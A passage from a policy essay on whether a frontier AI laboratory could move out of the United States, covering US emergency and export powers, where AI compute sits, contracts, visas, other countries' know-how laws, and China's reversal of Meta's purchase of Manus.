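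The part of the opinion that applies the major questions doctrine would be more useful to a laboratory's lawyers. The doctrine requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt, and he treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariffs as a sign that the power did not exist. A laboratory could likewise argue that IEEPA has never been used to stop an American company from emigrating, and that this suggests it grants no such power.

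But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in that part. Three other justices reached the same result through ordinary interpretation, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. The text is also much clearer here, since the statute includes the words "prohibit", "transfer" and "exportation". A laboratory would probably do better to argue that the threat was domestic or that particular property had no foreign owner.

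### What Americans may do abroad

If a laboratory's American staff were already in London, the US government might try to restrict their work under section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its main export rule on this. The section requires Americans to get a licence to "support" certain activities, which includes doing any job or service that they know may assist those activities (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, text as of August 2026).

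Those activities are limited to work on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and to military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. An American who adapted a model for Chinese military intelligence would need a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumptively deny. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces these categories to the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could not simply add commercial AI work to them.

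BIS has stretched the categories before, though. The same section requires licences for Americans who help to make advanced chips in China, because BIS says this work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS might reason in the same way about a frontier model that could help someone design a pathogen. If it copied the chip provision closely, the new rule would still not cover a move to London, because that provision exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed allied countries, unless owners from China or other arms-embargoed countries hold a majority.

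Congress has since extended the statute to foreign military, security and intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* used that extension to propose wider rules that would cover work for foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies. The August 2026 text did not include the proposed rules, and they would not cover ordinary commercial work.

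The president could go further by using IEEPA to sanction the relocated company, which would generally bar Americans, wherever they live, from working for it or selling it services. That would be an extraordinary step against a company in an allied country, but it would close much of the gap that section 744.6 leaves.

### Secrecy and political will

Redwood Research's third premise is convincing when a whole company tries to move. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the move. A frontier developer would also need to move millions of chips, most of them in known data centres, whereas smugglers often carry a few thousand at a time. Cloud providers, banks and shipping companies would have to obey the same orders, so the company would have little outside help.

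Weights are easy to hide because they are a file. According to the essay, if a highly capable model appeared abroad without a visible training run, it would reveal that the weights had been stolen or transferred. This would help prosecutors, but it would come too late to recover the copy abroad. The company would still need chips to run the model and customers to pay for it. Redwood Research acknowledges that a developer might survive abandoning its American assets if it was already far ahead of everyone else.

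On political will, the essay compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. It predicts weeks of front-page coverage and fear that other companies would follow. It also cites the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called AI dominance a national security imperative, and the government's purchase of a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

The same administration has allowed advanced chips to go to China, so it might also let a laboratory leave. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, and that officials can defend them as a way to make other countries depend on American technology. Neither argument applies to a laboratory's departure. Officials can also halt chip sales later, but they would struggle to force a company to come back. This difference is the most persuasive because it gives even a government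 that dislikes export controls a reason to act early.

In 2026 the US government was willing to act but hard to predict. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new models because he did not want to threaten the US lead over China. In June the White House issued a slimmer version, then imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic. Stan reported that in October Emil Michael said the executive branch had many other tools for keeping AI companies in line, including Justice Department enforcement.

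A laboratory therefore could not count on being allowed to leave, and its threats to do so should carry less weight with legislators. But the essay's prediction depends on the departure shocking people, and some departures would not.

### Departures that would be harder to stop

A company could move over several years by opening a research office in London, renting a British data centre, training its next model there and only later placing itself under a British parent company. Under the rules of December 2026, none of the first three steps would ordinarily need an export licence, and none would look much like an emergency. Redwood Research still expects a backlash, and notes that the 2025 rule, since rescinded, would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The government could stop the process at any stage with a new order, but it would first have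 to decide that a new office or data centre meant the company was starting to leave.

The final step might trigger a power that the essay does not discuss. Without declaring an emergency, the president can block a deal that gives a foreign person control of an American company if it threatens national security, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. A sale to a British buyer would qualify, but putting the company under a new British parent with mostly American shareholders generally would not, because the committee's regulations do not normally count such a parent as foreign.

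Both main statutes can still be used against a company that moves to an allied country. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and a British interest meets that requirement just as a Chinese one does. BIS can also require licences for allied countries, as it did in June. It is harder to say whether the US government would accept a dispute with a friendly government. Redwood Research suggests that the US could limit the damage by prosecuting executives and cutting off particular services, such as American cloud computing.

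It gives three precedents for pressuring allies: making foreign banks disclose Americans' accounts, threatening allies over chip exports to China, and using sanctions to make European companies comply with US policy on Iran. In all three, the United States wanted help against someone else, whereas here the ally would have more reason to resist because it would be giving up a frontier laboratory of its own. Allies that depend heavily on American trade and defence might still comply.

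Existing powers matter less to a young company. Suppose a dozen researchers have rented their computing power, trained no important model and raised little money. They have no chips to export, and they need no licence to take their general know-how to Britain. The president could in theory declare an emergency and freeze their bank account, but they would lose little and could raise money again in London. He would also have to know that these researchers were important enough to stop. Redwood Research's argument is about companies already at the frontier, and it gives little reason to think that the government would stop the founders of a future frontier company from leaving.

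Staff who resign are the hardest to stop from leaving. IEEPA exempts transactions ordinarily incident to travel, including living expenses abroad, and personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Redwood Research accepts that its measures probably would not prevent individuals from leaving with their own money. If departing staff took files, prosecutors could use the laws against stealing trade secrets, but those laws do not stop people from using their general skill. BIS could put specific training methods on the control list, and an engineer who explained them to colleagues in London would then be exporting them. This control would be difficult to enforce for methods an engineer remembers.

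According to the essay, remembered expertise would probably not be enough to compete with the laboratories left behind. That is plausible for the first year or two, since the new company would start without weights, code or chips, but it is less certain over a longer period. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and built a substantial AI company with American chips, and the US government did not try to stop them. Mistral has not caught up with the leading American laboratories, but staff could leave those laboratories in larger numbers than Mistral's founders did.

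### States that restrict the departure of know-how

The United States would have to adapt general trade and emergency laws to stop a laboratory from leaving. Some other countries have laws written to govern technology leaving the country. China has used its powers to reverse the sale of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore. Israel, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower laws.

Israel's law on industrial research and development requires a company that has taken grants from the Israel Innovation Authority to get approval from the authority's research committee before it transfers the resulting know-how abroad, even if it has repaid the grants. The company usually also has to pay a fee, which depends on the share of its research that the grants paid for and is generally capped at six times the grants plus interest. The cap falls to three times if the company keeps most of its research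 jobs in Israel for three years. Transferring the know-how without approval is a crime.

The fee would hardly deter a frontier developer. A company that had received $2 million in grants would pay at most about $12 million plus interest, and one that had taken no grants would owe nothing. Tax can cost more, even when the state does not forbid the departure. Microsoft bought the Israeli software company Gteko in 2006 for about $90 million, then took over its staff and bought its intellectual property for roughly $26 million. In 2017 an Israeli district court agreed with the tax authority that Gteko had transferred almost its whole business and should have paid tax on a much higher value.

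South Korea's industrial technology protection act covers private research too. The government keeps a list of national core technologies in fields such as chips, displays and batteries. A company needs the industry minister's approval to export one it developed with state research funds. Otherwise it must report the export beforehand, and the minister can stop it. Similar rules apply to foreign takeovers. Since July 2025, anyone who illegally takes a core technology abroad for use there has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, or more than $4 million.

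The Korean system can handle a gradual move because the company has to apply before each transfer. LG Display needed approval to build a plant in Guangzhou using its OLED display technology. The government approved the plant in December 2017 after about five months, on conditions that included tighter security and continued investment in South Korea. The act also covers individuals. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

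Taiwan puts more of its restrictions on people. Those who work on national core key technologies with enough government funding need official approval to travel to mainland China, even for three years after they leave the job. Travelling without approval can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Under 2022 amendments to the National Security Act, stealing trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign state or its organisations carries five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million).

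Before those amendments, Taiwanese companies depended on contracts and ordinary trade-secret law. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. In 2015, six years after he left, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that kept him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. He later joined SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Prosecutors first used the 2022 offence in August 2025, when they charged three engineers over TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. The travel rule would not have stopped Liang from going to South Korea, and that offence applies only if prosecutors can show that someone took secrets rather than just experience.

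## Capital, compute, contracts and staff that keep laboratories at home

Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to leave the United States even if the government did nothing to stop them. They rent most of their computing power from American companies, some of which also invest in them and sell their products. Replacing the data centres they use would take years, and their rivals would keep training new models in the meantime.

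### Where the computing power is

Redwood Research looked for good estimates of where every frontier company's computing power is and found none. The best substitute, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, covers all AI computing, whoever uses it. Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

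Frontier developers probably depend on American sites even more than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had computing power equivalent to more than a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, including about 470,000 on one Amazon campus in Indiana. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had the equivalent of another 200,000. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's sites are harder to trace, but Redwood Research notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The leading American developers therefore seem likely to have more than 80 per cent of their computing power there.

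Large training runs need large sites, and those are mostly American too. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has only three of the 60 largest. Europe has even less to offer a departing laboratory. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing below 5 per cent in 2025. Europe's major known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Anthropic's campus in Indiana.

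Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic would have few chips to take abroad, unlike the departing company imagined by Redwood Research, which tries to take millions. They would have to keep renting in the United States or find new suppliers abroad.

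Relocated laboratories that rented computing power from abroad would risk being cut off. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a March 2026 essay, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that if Anthropic moved to Europe, Washington could easily stop it from using Amazon's American data centres, even through a US subsidiary.

### The Nscale agreement

Using a foreign supplier does not protect a developer from being cut off by Washington if the supplier's data centre is in the United States. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a two-year-old London company, $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the site is in West Virginia, where the first Nvidia chips are due to start running in late 2027. The British government has some influence over Nscale, but it could not keep the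 West Virginia site running for a customer that Washington had cut off.

Nscale's British project has gone less well. Grid connection problems delayed its planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, which Nscale had promoted as Britain's largest for AI, and Microsoft withdrew from it in October. A day later, *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Nscale was negotiating a second agreement with Anthropic, about the same size as the first and again in West Virginia. Microsoft had also withdrawn from the West Virginia campus, but Anthropic replaced it the same summer.

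Such contracts also make leaving expensive. Anthropic has signed for another $50 billion of computing with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, bringing these three agreements alone to $140 billion. Long-term computing contracts usually charge for reserved capacity even if the customer doesn't use it. If Anthropic moved to London, it would probably still owe much of this money while paying for replacements.

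### How long new data centres would take

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large AI data centre takes 24 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United Arab Emirates is slightly faster than the United States, at 22 months, before any delay from the 2026 war with Iran. These estimates exclude early planning and permits, and the year or so that a site needs to reach full capacity.

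A British data centre approved in December 2026 would start running around October 2029 and reach full capacity in late 2030. These estimates are for a 100-megawatt site, whereas Anthropic already used about 1,400 megawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A rival that only doubled its capacity each year would still have about seven times its December 2026 capacity by October 2029.

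The direct financial cost of the delay is easier to bear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site about $543 million, or 5.5 per cent of the site's lifetime value. At the same rate, Britain's extra ten months would cost about $2 billion for the 460 megawatts in the first Nscale agreement. A patient company could accept that, but a frontier developer has more to lose because a weaker model brings in fewer customers and less money to train the next one.

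A company could save time by renting sites already under construction abroad, but few are large enough. Leicht counted about 57,000 AI chips in the European Union's public supercomputing network, compared with roughly a million that Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic. He expected that the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are large public-private computing centres, would not open before 2028. Xinhua's "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team" (November 2026) reports that the EU plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, which is less than Anthropic will pay Nscale.

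New sites also need chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones (Taipei Times, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing and says new factories take years to build. A relocated developer would have to compete for the same limited supply. It could not turn to China's Huawei instead, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

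Anthropic's heavy reliance on chips designed by its cloud suppliers is a further problem. Amazon's Trainium2 plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If Amazon stopped supplying these chips, Anthropic would have to find other hardware and adapt its software to it. Amazon could stop supplying them without an order from Washington, if its contract allowed.

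### Investors, share listings and banks

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest up to $40 billion. Anthropic has also considered running its own data centres. London Mercury's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relays reporting from The Information, describes more than a dozen preliminary leases, all in the United States. Google might guarantee the rent. The leases would make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies' buildings but add to its commitments in the United States.

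A relocated developer could keep its American shareholders unless the government intervened, but it would have difficulty raising its next round. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the round would pay for little more than a year and a half. Sovereign wealth funds could supply some of the money, but few investors outside the United States could provide such sums repeatedly.

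Leicht thinks that a planned share listing also keeps Anthropic in the United States. The company wanted to list before OpenAI, to attract investors looking for their first direct stake in a large AI developer. Relocating would mean reassuring banks and investors again, possibly for a smaller listing in London. Anthropic confidentially filed for a US listing in early June. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported at the time that the company might go public as early as the autumn.

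Leicht's argument about timing is persuasive, but a company does not have to be American to list in New York. Nscale was preparing to do so in October while based in London. A developer with a British parent could do the same, as long as it did not change its structure in the middle of the offering. Once listed, it would have to tell shareholders about a planned move and would usually need their vote, which would give the government plenty of warning.

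Ordinary banking would be the easiest thing to replace, since banks outside the United States also hold dollars and make dollar payments. But Redwood Research points out that a company under US sanctions would lose access to any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, which includes essentially every major one.

### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

Most customers need an AI supplier they can buy from, whether or not it is American. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 attributed about 22 per cent of the use of its Claude models to the United States, more than to any other country. The American share of revenue is probably higher, because large companies pay much more than casual users.

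Some of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that these sales brought in about $1 billion in 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of what Anthropic earned from running its models for customers. If the cloud companies dropped Claude after a move, Anthropic could try to sell to these customers directly, but it would have to negotiate many of the contracts itself, and many customers prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use.

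Government customers are different because they can stop buying for political reasons. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. According to Leicht, the designation would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Martin reported in June that the blacklisting would take effect later in the year.

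Anthropic's direct loss from its dispute with the Pentagon was small. Its main Pentagon contract, awarded in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million, while its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. The larger danger was a ban that made contractors choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, so such a ban could have threatened Anthropic's computing supply as well as its sales.

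Anthropic stayed in the United States despite the dispute. Over the following months, it filed for a US listing, rented xAI's data centre in Memphis and signed the West Virginia agreement. The dispute gave Anthropic a reason to want more independence from Washington but did not make any of its American suppliers easier to replace.

### Researchers and visas

Staff have more freedom to leave, and many of them came from abroad. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* classified leading AI researchers by the country of their first degree. Of those working at American institutions in 2022, 37 per cent had American first degrees and 38 per cent had Chinese ones. A first degree is a rough guide to where someone was born, and the figures include researchers at universities, but frontier laboratories recruit from the same group.

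US immigration policy gives some of these researchers a reason to work elsewhere. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers, and Congress limits most companies to a combined 85,000 new ones a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for workers outside the country, initially for one year. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing can afford the payment, but it has no quick way to get an employee permanent residence, which workers born in India can wait decades for. The June export order added another worry, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its newest models.

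The strongest researchers can often avoid the H-1B limit through the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. For others, hiring them at a foreign office can be the simplest solution. Research on earlier visa limits finds that multinational companies responded partly by hiring abroad. This moves some jobs, but the headquarters and data centres stay.

Host countries can make moving more attractive to researchers. Britain's Global Talent visa does not tie them to one employer and lets their partners work. In the United States, the partner of someone on an O-1 visa needs separate permission to work. Some researchers would also be moving closer to their parents.

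Family ties can also keep people in California, where a partner may have a job and children may be at school. A researcher in San Francisco who refuses to move can join a nearby rival. A company could get visas for a willing team within months, but it would lose some of the unwilling staff, and its competitors would be the first to hire them.

### Growth in London and Singapore

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding abroad, but opening an office is not the same as relocating. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took space in London for 800 people, about four times its staff there, and OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in the city in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Mike Wiseman, an executive at the property developer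 British Land, told CNBC that the expansion was "all about talent".

These offices leave the companies under US control. The US government can cut off a London researcher's access to a model whose weights and chips are in Indiana, as the June order showed. Anthropic's London office would begin to look like part of a relocation if the company trained its main models in Britain, kept the weights there, or gave a British parent company control of the business.

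The Singapore expansions are further from relocation. Anthropic opened an office there in October and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and testing. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that neither came with a figure for money or jobs. OpenAI had announced a laboratory in Singapore in May, with about 200 roles and S$300 million (roughly US$235 million). Its president said the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so the Singapore commitment is less than 0.5 per cent of that.

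Foreign offices make a later move easier. A company that wanted to leave might already have several hundred researchers in London, managers who knew the country, and a legal entity that could sign leases, but it would still have to find the computing power.

### What host governments can offer

Leicht does not think American allies can attract an entire frontier laboratory soon. He suggests that they compete for a sizeable minority of its computing and business. A government contract is the quickest offer, since ministers can award one immediately. Governments could also steer sovereign wealth and pension funds towards the laboratory, lower its taxes, and use their companies' position in the chip supply chain to give it better access to equipment.

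He also wants hosts to relax copyright and data protection rules enough that developers can train there as freely as in the United States. This may matter more for relocation than the tax rate. Without these changes, a developer could open a large office and serve European customers from local data centres but still train its important models in the United States.

Host governments could do more by speeding up permits and grid connections than by offering subsidies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that losing typical state tax incentives costs a US data centre about $338 million over its life, well below the cost of a one-year delay. The American advantage in speed is fragile. If US projects took a year longer, the country would fall from second to fifth in their ranking of ten locations, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

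The UAE ranks first, but Iran has threatened OpenAI's planned data centre there, and chips sent to the country need a US licence. Other governments are already supporting more local computing. Epoch AI reports that projects backed by governments outside the United States accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Private companies own most of these projects, so a developer could rent computing power from them without asking a government to build anything.

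Leicht advises governments not to make their offers public. He argues that after the Pentagon dispute, the US administration knew Anthropic could not leave, so a European invitation would not have helped the company bargain. Anthropic would have had to reject it publicly to avoid further punishment. He recommends that governments present expansion abroad as investment in American companies and discuss it with Washington from the start. This might well work for a new data centre, but it would not help a company trying to escape American control, because Washington would retain a say in what moved.

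The host country would also gain power over the developer. Leicht sees this as a benefit for allies, who could threaten to shut a local data centre if the company stopped serving them. For the developer, it is a reason to divide its computing between countries rather than move it all to one. Two governments could then interfere with the company, but neither could shut down all of its computing.

### Smaller open-weight developers

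A smaller developer that publishes its weights has much less to replace. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes a main training run of under two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Leading open-weight models now need more computing power to train, but a developer training a model on V3's scale could rent enough chips from a European cloud company without waiting for a new data centre.

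A company that gives away its model weights needs fewer chips after training, because users can download the model and run it on their own hardware. It has no large cloud contract to abandon, and the US government cannot cut off its users by ordering it to close their accounts. Its staff may number in the dozens rather than the thousands. Its main commercial weakness is income, since giving away the weights leaves it with less to sell, and it may depend on a few investors.

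Host governments can make such a developer a realistic offer with the computing capacity they already have. The 57,000 chips in Europe's public supercomputers are far too few for Anthropic, but a training run the size of V3's would need less than 4 per cent of them.

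## Manus: from China to Singapore, and the sale that Beijing reversed

Smaller AI companies have less to move than frontier developers, and at least one has moved its headquarters for largely political reasons. Manus left China for Singapore in the summer of 2025, and nobody stopped it. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, even though Manus was based in Singapore. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its largest AI models, along with a registration requirement that could apply to a move like Manus's.

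### How Manus left

Manus began as a product of Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) dates the company's founding to 2022 and mentions offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing the web and writing a report. The company had not trained the large models that Manus mainly relied on. Ji Yichao, one of the founders, said at the time that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

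That spring the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and has required them to report investments in companies that develop smaller systems, down to 10^23 operations. In May the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was asking Benchmark about Manus. Benchmark could reasonably argue that the rules did not apply, since Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, but any later American investor would have faced the same questions.

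In July 2025 Manus closed most of its Chinese operations, laid off dozens of people and moved its global headquarters to Singapore, according to Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* The Chinese press reported that it had about 120 staff in China and that around 40 core engineers would move. The company also removed much of its Chinese online presence and began hiring in California and Tokyo.

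A Chinese company cannot transfer its registration to Singapore. Singapore has accepted such transfers since 2017, but only from countries whose own law allows them, and Chinese company law has no procedure for it. Founders usually set up a new Singapore company instead, often under an existing Cayman Islands holding company. They transfer the code, trademarks and customer contracts to the new company and offer new jobs to the staff they want to keep. The Chinese company then shrinks or closes.

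Transferring the code is the sensitive step because China treats an assignment of technology from a company in China to one abroad as a technology export, even if both belong to the same group. The company needs a licence if the technology is on the government's restricted list, but only has to register the contract if it is on neither the restricted nor the prohibited list.

Lin names access to advanced chips as a major reason for the move, though chips seem less important for Manus than for a company training large models. Funding and suppliers probably mattered more, because American funds found a Singapore company easier to back and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Lin also cites reports that Manus wanted to reduce its exposure to tightening Chinese regulation. None of these reasons involved controls on model weights, and China had no such controls in 2025.

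### The sale and its reversal

Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025. Meta told Nikkei Asia that no Chinese investors would keep a stake and that Manus would end its operations in China. The statement was probably meant to reassure Washington, but it also implied that Manus still had Chinese shareholders and some Chinese operations when it agreed to the sale.

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had summoned Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country.

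On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition on national security grounds and told the parties to cancel it. By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and had begun connecting it to Meta's own systems. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

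Separating the customers' data took longer. On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of the sale. They had until 23 August to back it up. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" but did not name the countries. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September the company was operating independently under its original founders.

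The order reversed the sale, but as announced it did not require Manus to return to China, so the founders kept their Singapore headquarters.

### The powers China used

The April order came from the office, hosted by the planning agency, that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Rules in force since January 2021 require foreign buyers to notify the office before they take control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including important information technology and "key technologies". The office can also review deals that nobody reported. If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so Meta could not appeal on the merits.

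These rules apply to investment inside China, and the agency's short public notice did not explain how they covered the purchase of a Singapore company. The most likely explanation is that part of the business was still Chinese. The rules cover indirect investment, so buying a foreign parent can count as buying its Chinese subsidiary. Lin cites a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Butterfly Effect itself remained based in China after the headquarters moved. Meta's promise to end Manus's Chinese operations is also consistent with this explanation.

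The origin of the technology gave China a second ground for the order. Engineers had built the first version of Manus in Beijing and Wuhan, so the code must have left the country. If any of it was on China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, moving it without a licence was illegal whether or not Meta later bought the company. The commerce ministry said in January that it was looking at this. An export violation is a weaker explanation for the order, because the catalogue did not yet list AI agents as such, and the ministry has not publicly accused Manus of an illegal export. China had used the catalogue in a similar way in 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the app's algorithm.

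Travel restrictions work differently because they apply to a person rather than a company. China's exit and entry law lets government departments stop a citizen from going abroad, without prior court approval, if they decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests. Xiao and Ji moved their company to Singapore but remained Chinese citizens, and according to the Financial Times they were in China when the restriction began. A founder who stays abroad is much harder to reach, though relatives and property in China may still give the authorities some influence.

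China also had influence over the buyer. Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise heavily on them to customers elsewhere. Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, roughly a ninth of its total and several times what it paid for Manus. Meta has not said that this affected its decision, but it seems to have had little reason to risk that revenue to keep one acquisition.

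### How far the case applies to a frontier developer

Lin argued in 2025 that young Chinese companies would find it easier to move early than to restructure later under pressure, as TikTok had to. Manus moved early, before China had any control on AI agents. This got the company out but did not protect its sale, and a sale is often how venture investors and founders get paid. Investors in the next Chinese company to move to Singapore now have to consider whether Beijing will let anyone buy it. A company that plans to stay independent is less exposed to this power because there is no acquisition to prohibit.

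Manus was also far easier to move than a frontier developer would be. It had perhaps a few dozen essential people, could rent other companies' models from anywhere, and had no large data centres. Its move is therefore weak evidence about whether a company like Anthropic could replace its computing capacity abroad. But Beijing intervened even though Manus had not trained a leading model, so it would presumably act sooner if a developer tried to leave with frontier weights.

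In the United States, a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also lead the president to reverse a deal that has already closed. If an American laboratory moved to London but left a research subsidiary in San Francisco, the committee could review a later sale to a foreign buyer. The committee could impose conditions on the American subsidiary or force its sale, but it would have a weaker claim over the London business. To avoid such a review, a company would have to leave nothing behind in the country, which Manus apparently had not managed even after closing most of its Chinese offices.

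American law differs more from Chinese law on restricting people's travel. US courts can take a defendant's passport, and the State Department can refuse passports in some cases. But US officials have no general power to stop a company's founders from leaving the country while reviewing its sale.

### What a Singapore address changes in the United States

Some American AI developers supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies but not the parent companies' offices in China. OpenAI and Google do not offer their models in mainland China. Both confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026).

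Constantin describes this as a gap in US export controls. If online use of a model is not an export, as critics of the June order argued, the gap exists no matter who owns the customer. The word "blacklisted" can also mislead. Tencent, for example, has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, but that list mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy and does not stop American companies from selling to Tencent.

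Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded companies more than half owned by companies headquartered in China or other unsupported countries, wherever the customer operates. Alibaba's Singapore unit would be excluded. Manus might have been allowed after its move, because its main backers included an American fund and its headquarters were no longer in China.

US controls on chips and investment also depend on who owns a company, not only on where it is based. A company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if it is based in Singapore. The Treasury's investment rules cover any company at least half owned by Chinese citizens or companies, so founders who move to Singapore but keep most of the shares may gain nothing under those rules. Moving helps most when non-Chinese investors also own more than half of the company.

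A Singapore address has recently become less useful for buying chips. Under the November 2026 chip rule, an independent Manus would apparently need a US licence for its own training cluster in Singapore, whereas it would have been exempt under Meta's ownership.

### China's proposed controls on weights

When Manus left, China had no specific control on exporting large models' weights. Officials began discussing one in June 2026, the same month as the US order against Anthropic. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

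Reuters reported in July that the discussions covered both open-weight and closed-weight models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which relays the report, adds that China might treat the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence and might limit who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. A funding limit could have stopped a company like Manus earlier, when Benchmark invested. Later that month, regulators were also consulting chip companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

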